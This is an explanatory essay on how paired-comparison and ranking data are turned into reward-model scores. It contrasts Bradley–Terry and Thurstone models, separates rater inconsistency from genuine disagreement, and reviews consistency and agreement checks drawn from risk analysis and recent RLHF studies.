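# Recovering Uncertainty in Group Preference Rankings for Reward Modeling

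## What a comparison shows and what a single reward score leaves out

In a paired comparison, a person judges which of two items is better. Psychologists have used these comparisons since the 1920s to assess qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. Risk analysts use them to question experts about events too rare to count, and AI developers use them to teach language models which responses people like. Here, "raters" means the people who make the comparisons, whether their field calls them experts, stakeholders or annotators.

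Analysts usually reduce raters' judgments to one number per item, which loses much of the information about how the raters disagreed. Some risk analysts have tried to recover that information by estimating how preferences are distributed across a group. Developers who train AI systems on human choices now face the same problem.

### From choices to scores

Decision theorists describe one person's preferences with utilities, numbers for how much that person values each item. Offered two items, the person picks the one with the higher utility. The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying them all by ten and then adding ten changes none of the person's choices, so a rater with utilities of 0.7 for response A and 0.6 for response B chooses the same way as one with utilities of 17 and 16.

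Comparing two raters' scores therefore requires an extra convention. Cooke (2008), in *UNIBALANCE*, the manual for a program that analyzes paired comparisons, assumes that all raters agree on two reference points, one better than every item under study and one worse. Setting these at 1 and 0 puts all raters on a common scale. The assumption is mild, but it does not establish that the better reference point is worth as much to one rater as to another.

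A reward model is a model, normally a neural network, that scores an AI system's responses so that developers can train the system on the scores. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, lay out the standard recipe, which has two stages. In the first, raters compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

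P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

For each comparison, the developer computes the log loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the order is wrong. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The result is a point-estimate Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response one score and in which the odds of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores.

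The second stage is reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to raise the average score. A penalty with weight β limits how far the language model can move from its original behavior. In the exact solution to this problem, the probability of each response is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward score.

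### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 raters each compare responses A and B once, and 60 pick A. The preference share for A, meaning the fraction of raters who prefer it, is 0.6. Writing d for the score gap r(A) − r(B), the total loss is −60 ln σ(d) − 40 ln(1 − σ(d)). It is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, so

d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

Only the gap matters. Scores of 0.405 and 0 fit exactly as well as 5.405 and 5.

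Suppose the second stage uses that gap to train a language model that initially writes A and B equally often. With β = 1, the trained model writes A 1.5 times as often as B, which matches the raters' split. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so A accounts for 98% of the cases where the model writes either response, though only 60% of the raters preferred it.

Whether that is a good outcome depends on who the raters were, and quite different groups produce the same 60 picks:

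- In a leaning group, every rater slightly prefers A but errs 40% of the time.
- In a divided group, 60 raters firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B.
- In a mostly indifferent group, 20 raters prefer A and the other 80 have no preference and guess. Half the guesses land on A, which on average makes 20 + 40 = 60.

The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.405 in all three groups, but always serving A affects them differently. It serves everyone in the leaning group well. In the mostly indifferent group, 20 people gain and nobody loses. In the divided group, 40 people get a response they firmly reject.

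The gap also doesn't measure how strongly raters feel. It depends only on the odds of a choice, so a hundred raters who all found A slightly better and never chose B by mistake would push the gap toward infinity, while the divided group's gap is 0.405 even though every rater in it may feel strongly.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Ten thousand raters answering once each would pin the preference share down very closely and still leave all these groups in play. Asking the same rater the same question again does help:

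| Group | Two different raters give different answers | One rater, asked twice, changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning | 48% | 48% |
| Divided | 48% | 0% |
| Mostly indifferent | 48% | 40% |

The first column is the same throughout because it depends only on the preference share (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that, in general, if A counts as +1 and B as −1, the variance across raters of their long-run average answers is twice the difference between the two columns. That variance is 0 for the leaning group, 0.96 for the divided one and 0.16 for the mostly indifferent one. The calculation assumes that raters answer afresh the second time. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more settled than they are.

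### Three kinds of uncertainty

Estimation uncertainty comes from having too few comparisons. Six picks out of ten give the same gap of 0.405 as 6,000 out of 10,000, but the estimate from the larger sample is more reliable. Risk analysts routinely attach error bars to such gaps. Collecting more comparisons reduces the uncertainty, and a developer who cannot collect more should at least avoid training hard on a gap that might be zero.

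Rater inconsistency is variation in one person's answers, such as a changed answer to a repeated question or a cycle in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Adding raters averages the errors out of the estimate but doesn't make each answer more reliable. For that, the developer does better to improve the task, with clearer instructions, shorter sessions and perhaps an option to say that the responses are equally good. Dismissing a few careless raters is unlikely to be enough. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's answers in the PluriHarms dataset varied within a theme, relative to a random baseline for that annotator. Most annotators varied less than their baseline, but their scores formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad annotators to remove.

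Disagreement is a stable difference between people's preferences, and no amount of data reduces it. The developer has to decide whether to follow the majority, look for a response both groups can accept, or give different users different responses. Better statistics can show how large each group is, but not which one the system should serve.

These are often confused, partly because people usually call all of them noise. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "label noise" among the problems of preference data and explains that annotators may make mistakes or disagree, as though these were one defect. It treats ambiguity separately, using the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds wordy. The confusion matters when data is cleaned. *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that most models of annotator competence treat consensus as correct and dissent as error, and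 so risk discarding the valid judgments of a minority. In the divided group, such a filter would count 40 people with clear preferences as bad raters.

Even work that aims to preserve disagreement may define it narrowly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models cases in which annotators agree on the winner but grade the loser differently, for example as "normal" or "bad". Its definition excludes cases in which annotators pick opposite winners.

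Reward models that report their own uncertainty do not automatically fix this. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for such models, adopts the common assumption that random noise in the labels accounts for all the variation that more data cannot remove. The only uncertainty left in the reward itself then comes from limited knowledge. Given enough comparisons, such a model can therefore report almost no uncertainty about a reward gap of 0.405, whether the raters were individually unsure or disagreed with one another.

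### A short history

The psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples on different occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone proposed that each item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, the share of judgments favoring one item determines the distance between the two typical values. In the simplest version of the law, a 60% share puts them 0.36 apart, in units of the spread of a single item's impressions. The scale depends on the observer's inconsistency, because the distance couldn't be calculated if the observer always picked the same item.

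To apply the law to a group whose members each judged a pair once, Thurstone had to assume that impressions vary across people much as they vary within one person. He thought this assumption safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudice for or against some element of the item, but the divided group is split in this way. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he also stated that the proportions in the law are not proportions of correct judgments, since a quality like excellence has no outside standard of correctness.

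The Bradley–Terry formula used in today's reward models arose separately from Thurstone's model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). It uses a logistic curve where Thurstone's model uses a bell curve, and in practice the two usually give very similar results. Duncan Luce justified the formula in 1959 with the choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. Anyone whose choices satisfy this axiom follows the Bradley–Terry formula on every pair.

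Risk analysts came to the method through nuclear safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they needed probabilities for operators' mistakes and had almost no data. Seaver and Stillwell (1983), in *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described several ways to get them from experts. One was to ask which of two mistakes is more likely and apply Thurstone's law to the answers, on the grounds that people judge relative likelihood better than they estimate tiny numbers. In *Paired comparison methods*, van Dorp makes the same argument, noting that nobody is born with a feel for a probability of one in a million. Because the resulting scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, the analysts needed at least two mistakes of known probability to convert it into probabilities.

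Paired comparisons did less well in the field test. Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984), in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, tested them against direct numerical estimates on 35 reactor tasks. Expert judgment performed reasonably well, but asking for numbers directly was easier and seemed to give better results. Risk analysts continued to use paired comparisons anyway. Mazzuchi, Linzey and Brunin (2007), in *A Paired Comparison Experiment for Gathering Expert Judgment*, used them to assess the risk from aircraft wiring.

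Machine-learning researchers adopted the Bradley–Terry formula to learn reward functions from human choices, and by the early 2020s they were using it to train language models. The mathematics transferred to this use more easily than the interpretation did. Experts who disagree about a reactor operator's chance of misreading a gauge cannot all be right, because that chance has a true value, but two people who disagree about how long an answer should be may both be right about what they want.

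### One utility function or many

Cooke's manual gives both readings of a preference share. Under Bradley–Terry, the share estimates the chance that an expert drawn at random from the population prefers the item, which allows for a divided group. Under Thurstone, each item has a "true value" that every expert perceives with some error, so the share describes a group that leans one way, with disagreement coming from that error.

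Neslo and Cooke (2011), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, argue that the proper target for modeling a group's preferences is the distribution of utility functions across its members, which they estimate with a technique called probabilistic inversion. They call looking for the utility function of a group "a fool's errand". Leonard Savage's classical theory of rational choice gives a utility function to each rational individual but not to a group. Evidence can bring people's beliefs about the world closer together, but observation does nothing comparable for their utilities, so two well-informed people may always have different preferences without either making a mistake.

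Suppose a third of a group ranks three responses A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of the group prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities. Bradley–Terry gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

One objection is that real people break Savage's axioms all the time. Neslo and Cooke reply that this threatens the theory no more than bad reasoning threatens logic. That seems a fair defense of the axioms as an ideal, but it is of limited help to a developer, whose training data still contains choices that violate them. Neslo and Cooke accept this in practice, and argue that inconsistent answers make it more urgent to test any fitted model on choices that were not used to fit it.

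There is still a strong practical case for a single score. Reinforcement learning needs one number to maximize. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert says that reducing preferences to rewards made the optimization tractable, but he also blames that reduction for many of the biases in the resulting models. Most of the data also suit a single score, since according to Lambert almost everyone trains on pairs marked only "chosen" and "rejected". Dumoulin and colleagues show that if one annotator chooses by Luce's rule, a reward model trained on enough comparisons recovers that annotator's underlying preferences exactly, apart from the arbitrary choice of zero. This guarantee does not hold when the comparisons come from two people with opposite tastes. In their simulation of one rater who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, the trained model serves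 lukewarm coffee.

The best argument for the single score may be that a language model has to send some response, so somebody has to settle the disagreement. Even a developer who knows the distribution of utilities has to choose between the 60 and the 40. Fitting a single score makes that choice automatically, and a developer who sees only the gap of 0.405 cannot tell that there was a choice to make.

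## Collecting comparisons and checking the raters

The most thorough way to collect comparisons is to show every rater every pair. With N items that takes N(N − 1)/2 questions, which is 36 for nine items and 435 for thirty. Neslo (2011), in *Discrete Decisions with Model Validation using Probabilistic Inversion*, wanted to value health states described on six scales with three levels each, which gives 729 states and 265,356 pairs. At 20 seconds a pair, one rater would need almost 1,500 hours. Van Dorp, in *An overview of Paired Comparison Methods*, advises keeping a session to one or two hours.

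Analysts therefore use fewer items, ask for rankings, or do both. Ranking five items gives ten pairwise comparisons, though Neslo says people can rank at most seven items at a time. In one application in Neslo's thesis, 64 experts picked and ranked the five worst and the five mildest of 30 threats to coastal ecosystems. In another, raters ranked 17 health states in five groups of five, and each group shared two states with the next.

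| Format | Example | Work for one rater | Pairs this settles | Check on one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9 types of ship | 36 choices | 36 of 36 | Cycles |
| Top and bottom ranking | 30 coastal threats | Rank 10 threats | 245 of 435 | None from the ranking itself |
| Overlapping small sets | 17 health states | 5 rankings of 5 | 46 of 136 | 4 repeated pairs |

Rankings save time but hide inconsistency. A ranking can't show that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, however carelessly they made it. Neslo instead checked the experts' rankings of 30 coastal threats against the threats' scores on five criteria, such as the area affected and the time to recover. For 23 of the threats, some other threat scored at least as high on every criterion. The experts still gave those 23 threats 22.4% of the first places. As Neslo points out, this doesn't make the experts inconsistent.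 They may have considered something outside the five criteria.

The overlapping groups give a rough test of each rater's consistency. A person who ranks at random has a one in 16 chance of keeping all four repeated pairs in the same order. Of the 19 raters of health states, 13 kept all four in the same order, and Neslo analyzed only those 13. A fairly reliable rater, with a 90% chance of keeping any one pair in the same order, would pass this test only 66% of the time. Of 19 such raters, 12 or 13 would pass on average, so the six whom Neslo dropped may have been as careful as the rest.

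### "No preference" and repeated questions

In Neslo's example, a group splits evenly between a red bus and a blue one. Like the groups in the previous section, it may be divided or indifferent. A "no preference" button lets indifferent people say so, and repeating a question identifies those who pick a side anyway.

It seems better to let raters declare ties. An analyst can later split a tie into half a point for each side, as someone seems to have done in van Dorp's ship data, but cannot recover a tie that the form did not allow. Cooke, however, recommends strict choices because the standard consistency and agreement coefficients assume them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual annotators declared ties in 0 to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus. The paper suggests that excessive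 ties obscure real differences in quality. But the same pattern would appear if those annotators saw no difference, and then a forced choice would only have turned their indifference into noise.

### Cycles in one rater's answers

A circular triad is a set of three items that a rater prefers in a circle. If the rater has compared all pairs of T items, there is no need to search for the triads one by one. Let aᵢ be the number of comparisons that item i won, and ā = (T − 1)/2 the average number of wins. The number of circular triads is then

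c = T(T² − 1)/24 − ½ Σ(aᵢ − ā)².

(Van Dorp's slide prints 12 where the formula needs 24.) The more evenly the wins are spread, the more cycles there must be.

Suppose a rater compares five responses and prefers A to all the others, B to C and D, C to D and E, D to E, and E to B. The responses have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, an average of 2. The squared deviations add up to 6, so c = 5 − 3 = 2. The two triads are B, C, E and B, D, E. Both come from the choice of E over B. If the rater had chosen B instead, the answers would give a perfect ranking from A to E.

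The coefficient of consistence puts the count on a scale from 0 to 1:

ζ = 1 − 24c/(T³ − T) if T is odd, and ζ = 1 − 24c/(T³ − 4T) if T is even.

Here ζ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6, a low score for one slip. If the rater had slipped on two neighbors in the ranking, say C and D, there would have been no cycle and ζ would have been 1. So ζ falls sharply for a slip between items far apart in the ranking but doesn't detect one between neighbors, where people are most likely to slip.

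To test for random answering, the analyst calculates how often a rater tossing a coin would produce so few cycles. The three comparisons among three items can be answered in eight ways, two of which are circular, so a coin-tosser's answers are circular for a quarter of all triads on average. With five items, a coin-tosser produces 2.5 cycles on average, and two or fewer 47% of the time. Since a coin-tosser produces no cycles 12% of the time, no rater can pass the test at the usual 5% level with only five items.

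For more than seven items, Cooke gives an approximation due to the statistician Maurice Kendall:

χ² = [8/(T − 4)] × [T(T − 1)(T − 2)/24 − c + ½] + d, with d = T(T − 1)(T − 2)/(T − 4)².

The analyst compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where a high value means fewer cycles than chance would give. In van Dorp's example, experts compare nine types of ship. A simulated random rater makes 24 circular triads out of a possible 30, and van Dorp sets the threshold at 13. All nine experts passed, with between 1 and 11 circular triads. The expert with 11 has a χ² of 37, which a random rater would exceed only about 1% of the time, but a ζ of only 0.63. Passing shows that a rater is more consistent than chance, which is a weak requirement for someone whose answers will train a model.

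Cooke advises considering whether to drop a rater who fails, but also notes that many cycles may mean the items are indistinguishable. It therefore makes sense to check first which items the cycles involve. The items are probably close if the other raters also split over them, while carelessness is more likely if everyone else separates them easily. The analyst can then repeat some questions and fit the final scale with and without the rater to see whether the result changes.

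### Agreement on a cycle

To measure agreement between raters, let a(ij) be the number of the E raters who prefer item i to item j. Then a(ij)(a(ij) − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of raters who agree on that preference. With Δ as the sum of these over all ordered pairs of items, the coefficient of agreement is

u = 2Δ / [E(E − 1)/2 × N(N − 1)/2] − 1.

The coefficient u is 1 when everyone gives the same answers. Van Dorp's ship experts have u = 0.413, so two of them picked at random agree on about 71% of pairs, far more than chance would produce.

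Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, uses ranks instead. Rank the items for each rater by how many comparisons they won, add up each item's ranks across the raters to get R(i), and let S be the sum of squared deviations of these totals from their average. Then

W = 12S / [E²(N³ − N)].

W is 1 when all the raters produce the same ranking and 0 when every item ends up with the same total. The two coefficients can give opposite verdicts, as three groups of three raters show:

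| Group | ζ of each rater | u | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rank A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All prefer A to B, B to C and C to A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One ranks A, B, C, one B, C, A and one C, A, B | 1 | −0.33 | 0 |

In the middle group, all the raters agree on every pair, so u is at its maximum. But each item wins once per rater, so there is no ranking to find. A whole group can share a cycle like this if each comparison draws attention to a different quality. For example, A might be more accurate than B, B shorter than C, and C politer than A. An analyst who looked only at W couldn't tell this group from the last one, whose members disagree with each other.

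Neither coefficient measures how settled anyone's opinion is. In the previous section, u is 0.03 for the leaning, divided and mostly indifferent groups alike, because it depends only on the 60 to 40 split they share. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) computes W for four annotators before using their consensus to choose an automatic judge, and takes a high value to mean that the preferences are stable. A high W supports the consensus, but it compares people with one another, so it cannot replace asking the same person the same question again.

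### One label per pair

Most of these checks need data that reward-model training does not normally use. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a preference record as a prompt, two responses and a label for the one the annotator prefers. Such a record does not show how many people rated the pair, so that number has to come from each dataset's documentation.

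If only one person labeled each pair, u is undefined because its denominator is zero, and W can't measure agreement because there is nothing to compare. Preferences also can't form a cycle if a prompt has only two responses. The developer can't check whether the rater would give the same answer again, either. The remaining checks are attention checks, response times and "golden questions" whose answers the developer already knows.

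Adding a few more raters helps less than one might hope. As an indication of the usual numbers, three datasets of harm ratings analyzed in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) average roughly 4, 5 and 11 ratings per text. Zhang and Çöltekin warn that standard tests for a split into two camps become unstable with around five ratings. Samples this small are also unreliable for pairwise comparisons. If 60% of the population prefers A, five random raters produce a majority for B 32% of the time and are unanimous 9% of the time.

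Repeating questions is fairly cheap. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (cited in the previous section by its running title, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between each original and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough for a reliable estimate, which seems optimistic, because a rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time could easily score anything from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats.

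### How consistent are raters?

The most direct evidence on pairs of AI responses comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Stronger preferences would be expected to be more consistent, but these rates come from only 46 and 29 comparisons, too few to rule out chance. Raters could also answer "about the same", so a changed answer was not always a reversal. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" cases. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a 2025 study of four language tasks in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time.

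Ghafouri and colleagues report much higher rates of inconsistency in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They counted an inconsistency whenever someone's scores for two very similar items differed by 15 points or more. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. For PRISM as a whole, they report an inconsistency rate of 19.9% in the main table and 54.9% in an appendix, with the same cutoff for similarity. The higher figure fits better with their statement that the typical annotator was inconsistent on more than half of such pairs. For PluriHarms they report 35.7%, but most of those cases involve prompts that they say should differ in harmfulness. Where the prompts were equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points. A change in scores also doesn't necessarily mean a change in preference, because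 a person who marks everything lower on a bad day may still prefer the same response.

The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix supports a figure of only 11.3%. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts, each rated by the same 100 people, so 17 flips is 11.3%. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of both experiments. Even 11.3% is hard to interpret, because PluriHarms deliberately favors borderline prompts, and a random half of the annotators would probably flip some of them too.

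### Removing raters

The reason to remove inconsistent raters is that random answers distort the results. *Golden Questions* models an annotator who sometimes answers properly and sometimes at random. If θ is the chance of a proper answer and p the true preference share, the observed share is θp + (1 − θ)/2. With p = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, the observed share is 0.65, and the Bradley–Terry gap falls from 1.39 to 0.62. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some answers reflect no preference, so no aggregation method can recover one from them. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were almost uncorrelated.

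The argument against filtering out inconsistent raters is that it changes who is in the group. In the mostly indifferent group, 20 raters prefer A and 80 guess. If we ask everyone often enough and drop all those who change their answer, only the 20 remain. A's share rises from 60% to 100%, and the data no longer include the 80 people who had no preference. In PluriHarms, the annotators whom Ghafouri and colleagues class as more consistent also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only them would make a safety model stricter. The researchers' measure is based on how much a person's scores vary within a theme, and it may not capture consistency. Since the prompts run from mild to severe, the scores of someone who carefully tells them apart will also vary.

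Raters with unusual views, such as the 40 dissenters in the divided group, would pass any test of repeated questions but would fail the consensus filters described in the previous section, and also golden questions based on the developer's own taste. Consistency checks also can't show whether raters understood the question in the same way, because people who interpret it differently may each answer with perfect consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

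A compromise is to keep everyone but give less consistent raters less weight. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots in social situations, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios to set these weights. Weighting still favors people with settled opinions, though less strongly than exclusion does. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves the reward model.

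### When a minority answer is an error

Much of this dispute depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or public opinion. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

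If four raters say that a response gives the correct dose of a medicine and one says it doesn't, somebody is wrong, because the correct dose is a matter of fact. The four could be wrong, and a pharmacist's answer should count for more than the majority's. Measuring agreement and using golden questions both make sense for judgments like this. The risk analysts' experts were also judging facts, so a low u was a problem.

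Now suppose the same five raters say which of two condolence messages they would rather receive, and one disagrees with the rest. If the developer wants evidence of what the public prefers, removing the dissenter biases the estimate. If the raters have authority, the dissent is a vote, and the developer should not delete it even if it loses. Coyne advises against both agreement measures and golden questions in these cases. Checks that a rater read the responses at all still seem fair, since a random click is neither evidence nor a vote. A rater who changes their mind is harder to classify, because the change weakens their answer as evidence of a stable preference, but voters don't lose their vote for changing their minds.

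Developers differ on whether to filter annotators by agreement. Anthropic, in work published in 2022, did not, and banned only a few people for very poor work. According to Coyne, OpenAI's InstructGPT project, from the same year, favored annotators who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. This suits its stated aim of matching the researchers' preferences, under which a minority answer was an error if the researchers disagreed with it. But OpenAI's instructions also asked annotators to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standard. Coyne argues that under such instructions some annotators will guess what the company wants while others follow their own views. Their disagreements then mix errors with preferences, and no later check on the labels can separate the two.

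## Fitting a group scale with error bars

The raters' answers give the analyst a preference share for every pair of items. Converting these shares into a score for each item requires an assumption about how people choose. That assumption also determines what a gap between two scores means, and the analyst calculates any error bar on the scale as if the assumption were true.

### Thurstone's law

In Thurstone's model, a rater's impression of item i, written Xᵢ, follows a bell curve with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the rater prefers i to j whenever Xᵢ is larger than Xⱼ. The difference Xᵢ − Xⱼ then follows a bell curve too, with mean μᵢ − μⱼ and standard deviation

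σᵢⱼ = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ),

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two impressions. The chance that the difference is above zero is Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/σᵢⱼ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Setting this chance equal to the observed preference share pᵢⱼ and solving for the means gives Thurstone's law of comparative judgment:

μᵢ − μⱼ = Φ⁻¹(pᵢⱼ) × σᵢⱼ.

Each pair of items gives one equation, so nine items give 36. But there are 54 unknowns: nine means, nine standard deviations and 36 correlations. Choosing a zero and a unit for the scale removes only two of them. Adding items doesn't help, because each new pair adds an unknown correlation along with its equation.

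The analyst therefore has to assume some of the unknowns away. The simplest version, called model C, takes all impressions to be equally variable and uncorrelated. Then σᵢⱼ is the same for every pair and can serve as the unit, which leaves

μᵢ − μⱼ = Φ⁻¹(pᵢⱼ).

Nine items now have eight unknown scores and 36 equations. No scores are likely to satisfy all 36 exactly, so the analyst picks those with the smallest total squared error. Model B lets the standard deviations differ slightly and allows a correlation, as long as it is the same for every pair. With a suitable choice of unit, the law becomes μᵢ − μⱼ = Φ⁻¹(pᵢⱼ)(σᵢ + σⱼ). Each item then has two unknowns, so there are more equations than unknowns when there are more than five items.

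*Stakeholder Preference Elicitation* (Cooke, 2005) gives an invented example in which ten people compare six cars. The Focus wins 60%, 80%, 80%, 60% and 70% of its comparisons with the other five. Applying Φ⁻¹ to these shares gives 0.25, 0.84, 0.84, 0.25 and 0.52. When everyone has compared every pair, the least-squares score is the sum of these values divided by the number of items, here 2.71/6 = 0.45.

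### Bradley–Terry and the imagined failure

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each item a positive value Vᵢ, whose logarithm is the reward score of the first section. If aᵢⱼ raters prefer i to j, and all the answers are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is

L = ∏ [Vᵢ/(Vᵢ + Vⱼ)]^aᵢⱼ × [Vⱼ/(Vᵢ + Vⱼ)]^aⱼᵢ,

with one such term for each pair. The best values are those that make L as large as possible. Setting the derivative of ln L to zero gives

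Vᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ/(Vᵢ + Vⱼ)],

where Wᵢ is the number of comparisons that item i won and nᵢⱼ is the number of times raters compared i with j. The analyst starts from any positive values, calculates the right-hand side, puts the results back in and repeats until the values stop changing.

This procedure fails if the items split into two sets and no item in one set ever beats an item in the other, because the gap between the sets then grows without limit. Such a split happens easily in small samples, since one item that wins every comparison is enough to cause it.

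The equation also shows that once every rater has compared every pair, the values depend only on each item's total wins, not on which items it beat. In Cooke's example, the Astra and the Ka each win 31 of 50 comparisons, so they get the same Bradley–Terry value, although the Astra beats the BMW only six times out of ten and the Ka beats it nine. Thurstone's model C scores them 0.27 and 0.31. The difference has little effect on predictions. Bradley–Terry gives the Focus a 58% chance of beating the Astra, and model C gives it 57%. Both give the Focus an 88% chance against the Rolls, which it beat in 80% of comparisons.

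The fitting method can matter more than the curve. Van Dorp's ship experts judged which vessels are more worrying to meet. When their answers are fitted by maximum likelihood, the method just described, recreational vessels come out 60 times as worrying as tankers. Least squares gives a ratio of 94 from the same answers.

Risk analysts reach the same formula by a different route, the negative exponential lifetime model. Each item is a component with a constant failure rate λᵢ. Asked which of two components is more likely to fail, the expert imagines running both and names the one that fails first. To find the chance that this is i, multiply the probability density of i failing at time t by the chance that j is still working, and add up over all times:

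P(i fails first) = ∫₀^∞ λᵢe^(−λᵢt) × e^(−λⱼt) dt = λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ).

(Cooke's manual prints λⱼ in the numerator, which would make the more reliable component the likelier one to fail first. Mazzuchi and colleagues print the correct formula.)

This is an odd account of expertise, because an expert who knew both failure rates could name the component with the higher rate and would have no reason to imagine a single trial. If all the experts knew the rates, every share would be 0% or 100% and the estimated ratios would be infinite. The model recovers the true ratio only if the experts' answers are as unreliable as the result of a single run of the two components.

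Mathematically, though, it is close to Thurstone's. The negative logarithm of such a lifetime follows an extreme-value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. Hamilton and colleagues explain that Thurstone's scheme produces the Bradley–Terry formula when the impressions follow this distribution.

### Turning scores into quantities

Thurstone's scores lie on an interval scale, so their zero and unit are conventions. Cooke compares utilities with temperatures. Boiling water is 6.6 times as hot as freezing water in degrees Fahrenheit but only 1.37 times as hot in kelvins, because the ratio of two readings depends on where the zero is set. Ratios of differences stay the same from one temperature scale to another.

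Bradley–Terry values lie on a ratio scale, so they can all be multiplied by the same positive constant without changing the model. If A's value V is 1.5 times B's, the odds of choosing A over B are 1.5 to 1 whatever the constant. A reward score is the natural logarithm of V, so only its zero is arbitrary. A gap of 0.405 between two scores always means odds of 1.5 to 1, but a response that scores 4 is not twice as good as one that scores 2, because that ratio depends on where the zero is set.

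Neither scale shows whether any of the items are good. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) points out that two people can give identical answers even though one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Two studies with no item in common can't go on one scale either. This problem is widespread in reward-model data because raters normally compare responses to the same prompt. Their choices can't show whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the worst answer to another, so any difference between those two answers' scores comes from the network.

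Risk analysts get around this with reference items, such as the mistakes of known probability in the first section. In the exponential-lifetime model, one known failure rate fixes the multiplier and therefore all the other rates, but Thurstone's scale needs two reference items. Suppose tasks that score 0 and 1 have known error probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, and each step up the scale multiplies the probability by the same amount. A task that scores 2 then has an error probability of 0.1. If the 0.01 should have been 0.03, the estimate for that task becomes 0.9, so a reference value that is off by a factor of three puts the result off by a factor of nine.

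The exponential-lifetime model needs only one reference item, but this depends on the logistic curve being right. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes a family of curves, due to the statistician Hal Stern, that shows how much this matters. Applied to failures, each curve describes an expert who imagines both components failing repeatedly and names the one that reaches s failures first. Setting s = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry formula. As s grows, the expert names the component with the higher failure rate almost every time, and as s approaches 0 the choice becomes a coin toss. A preference share of 60% implies that one component fails 1.5 times as often as the other if s is 1, but only about 1.12 times as often if s is 10. Comparing only two items isn't enough to determine which s is right. A second reference item largely corrects the error from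 a wrong s, because the analyst can stretch the scale until both known values fit.

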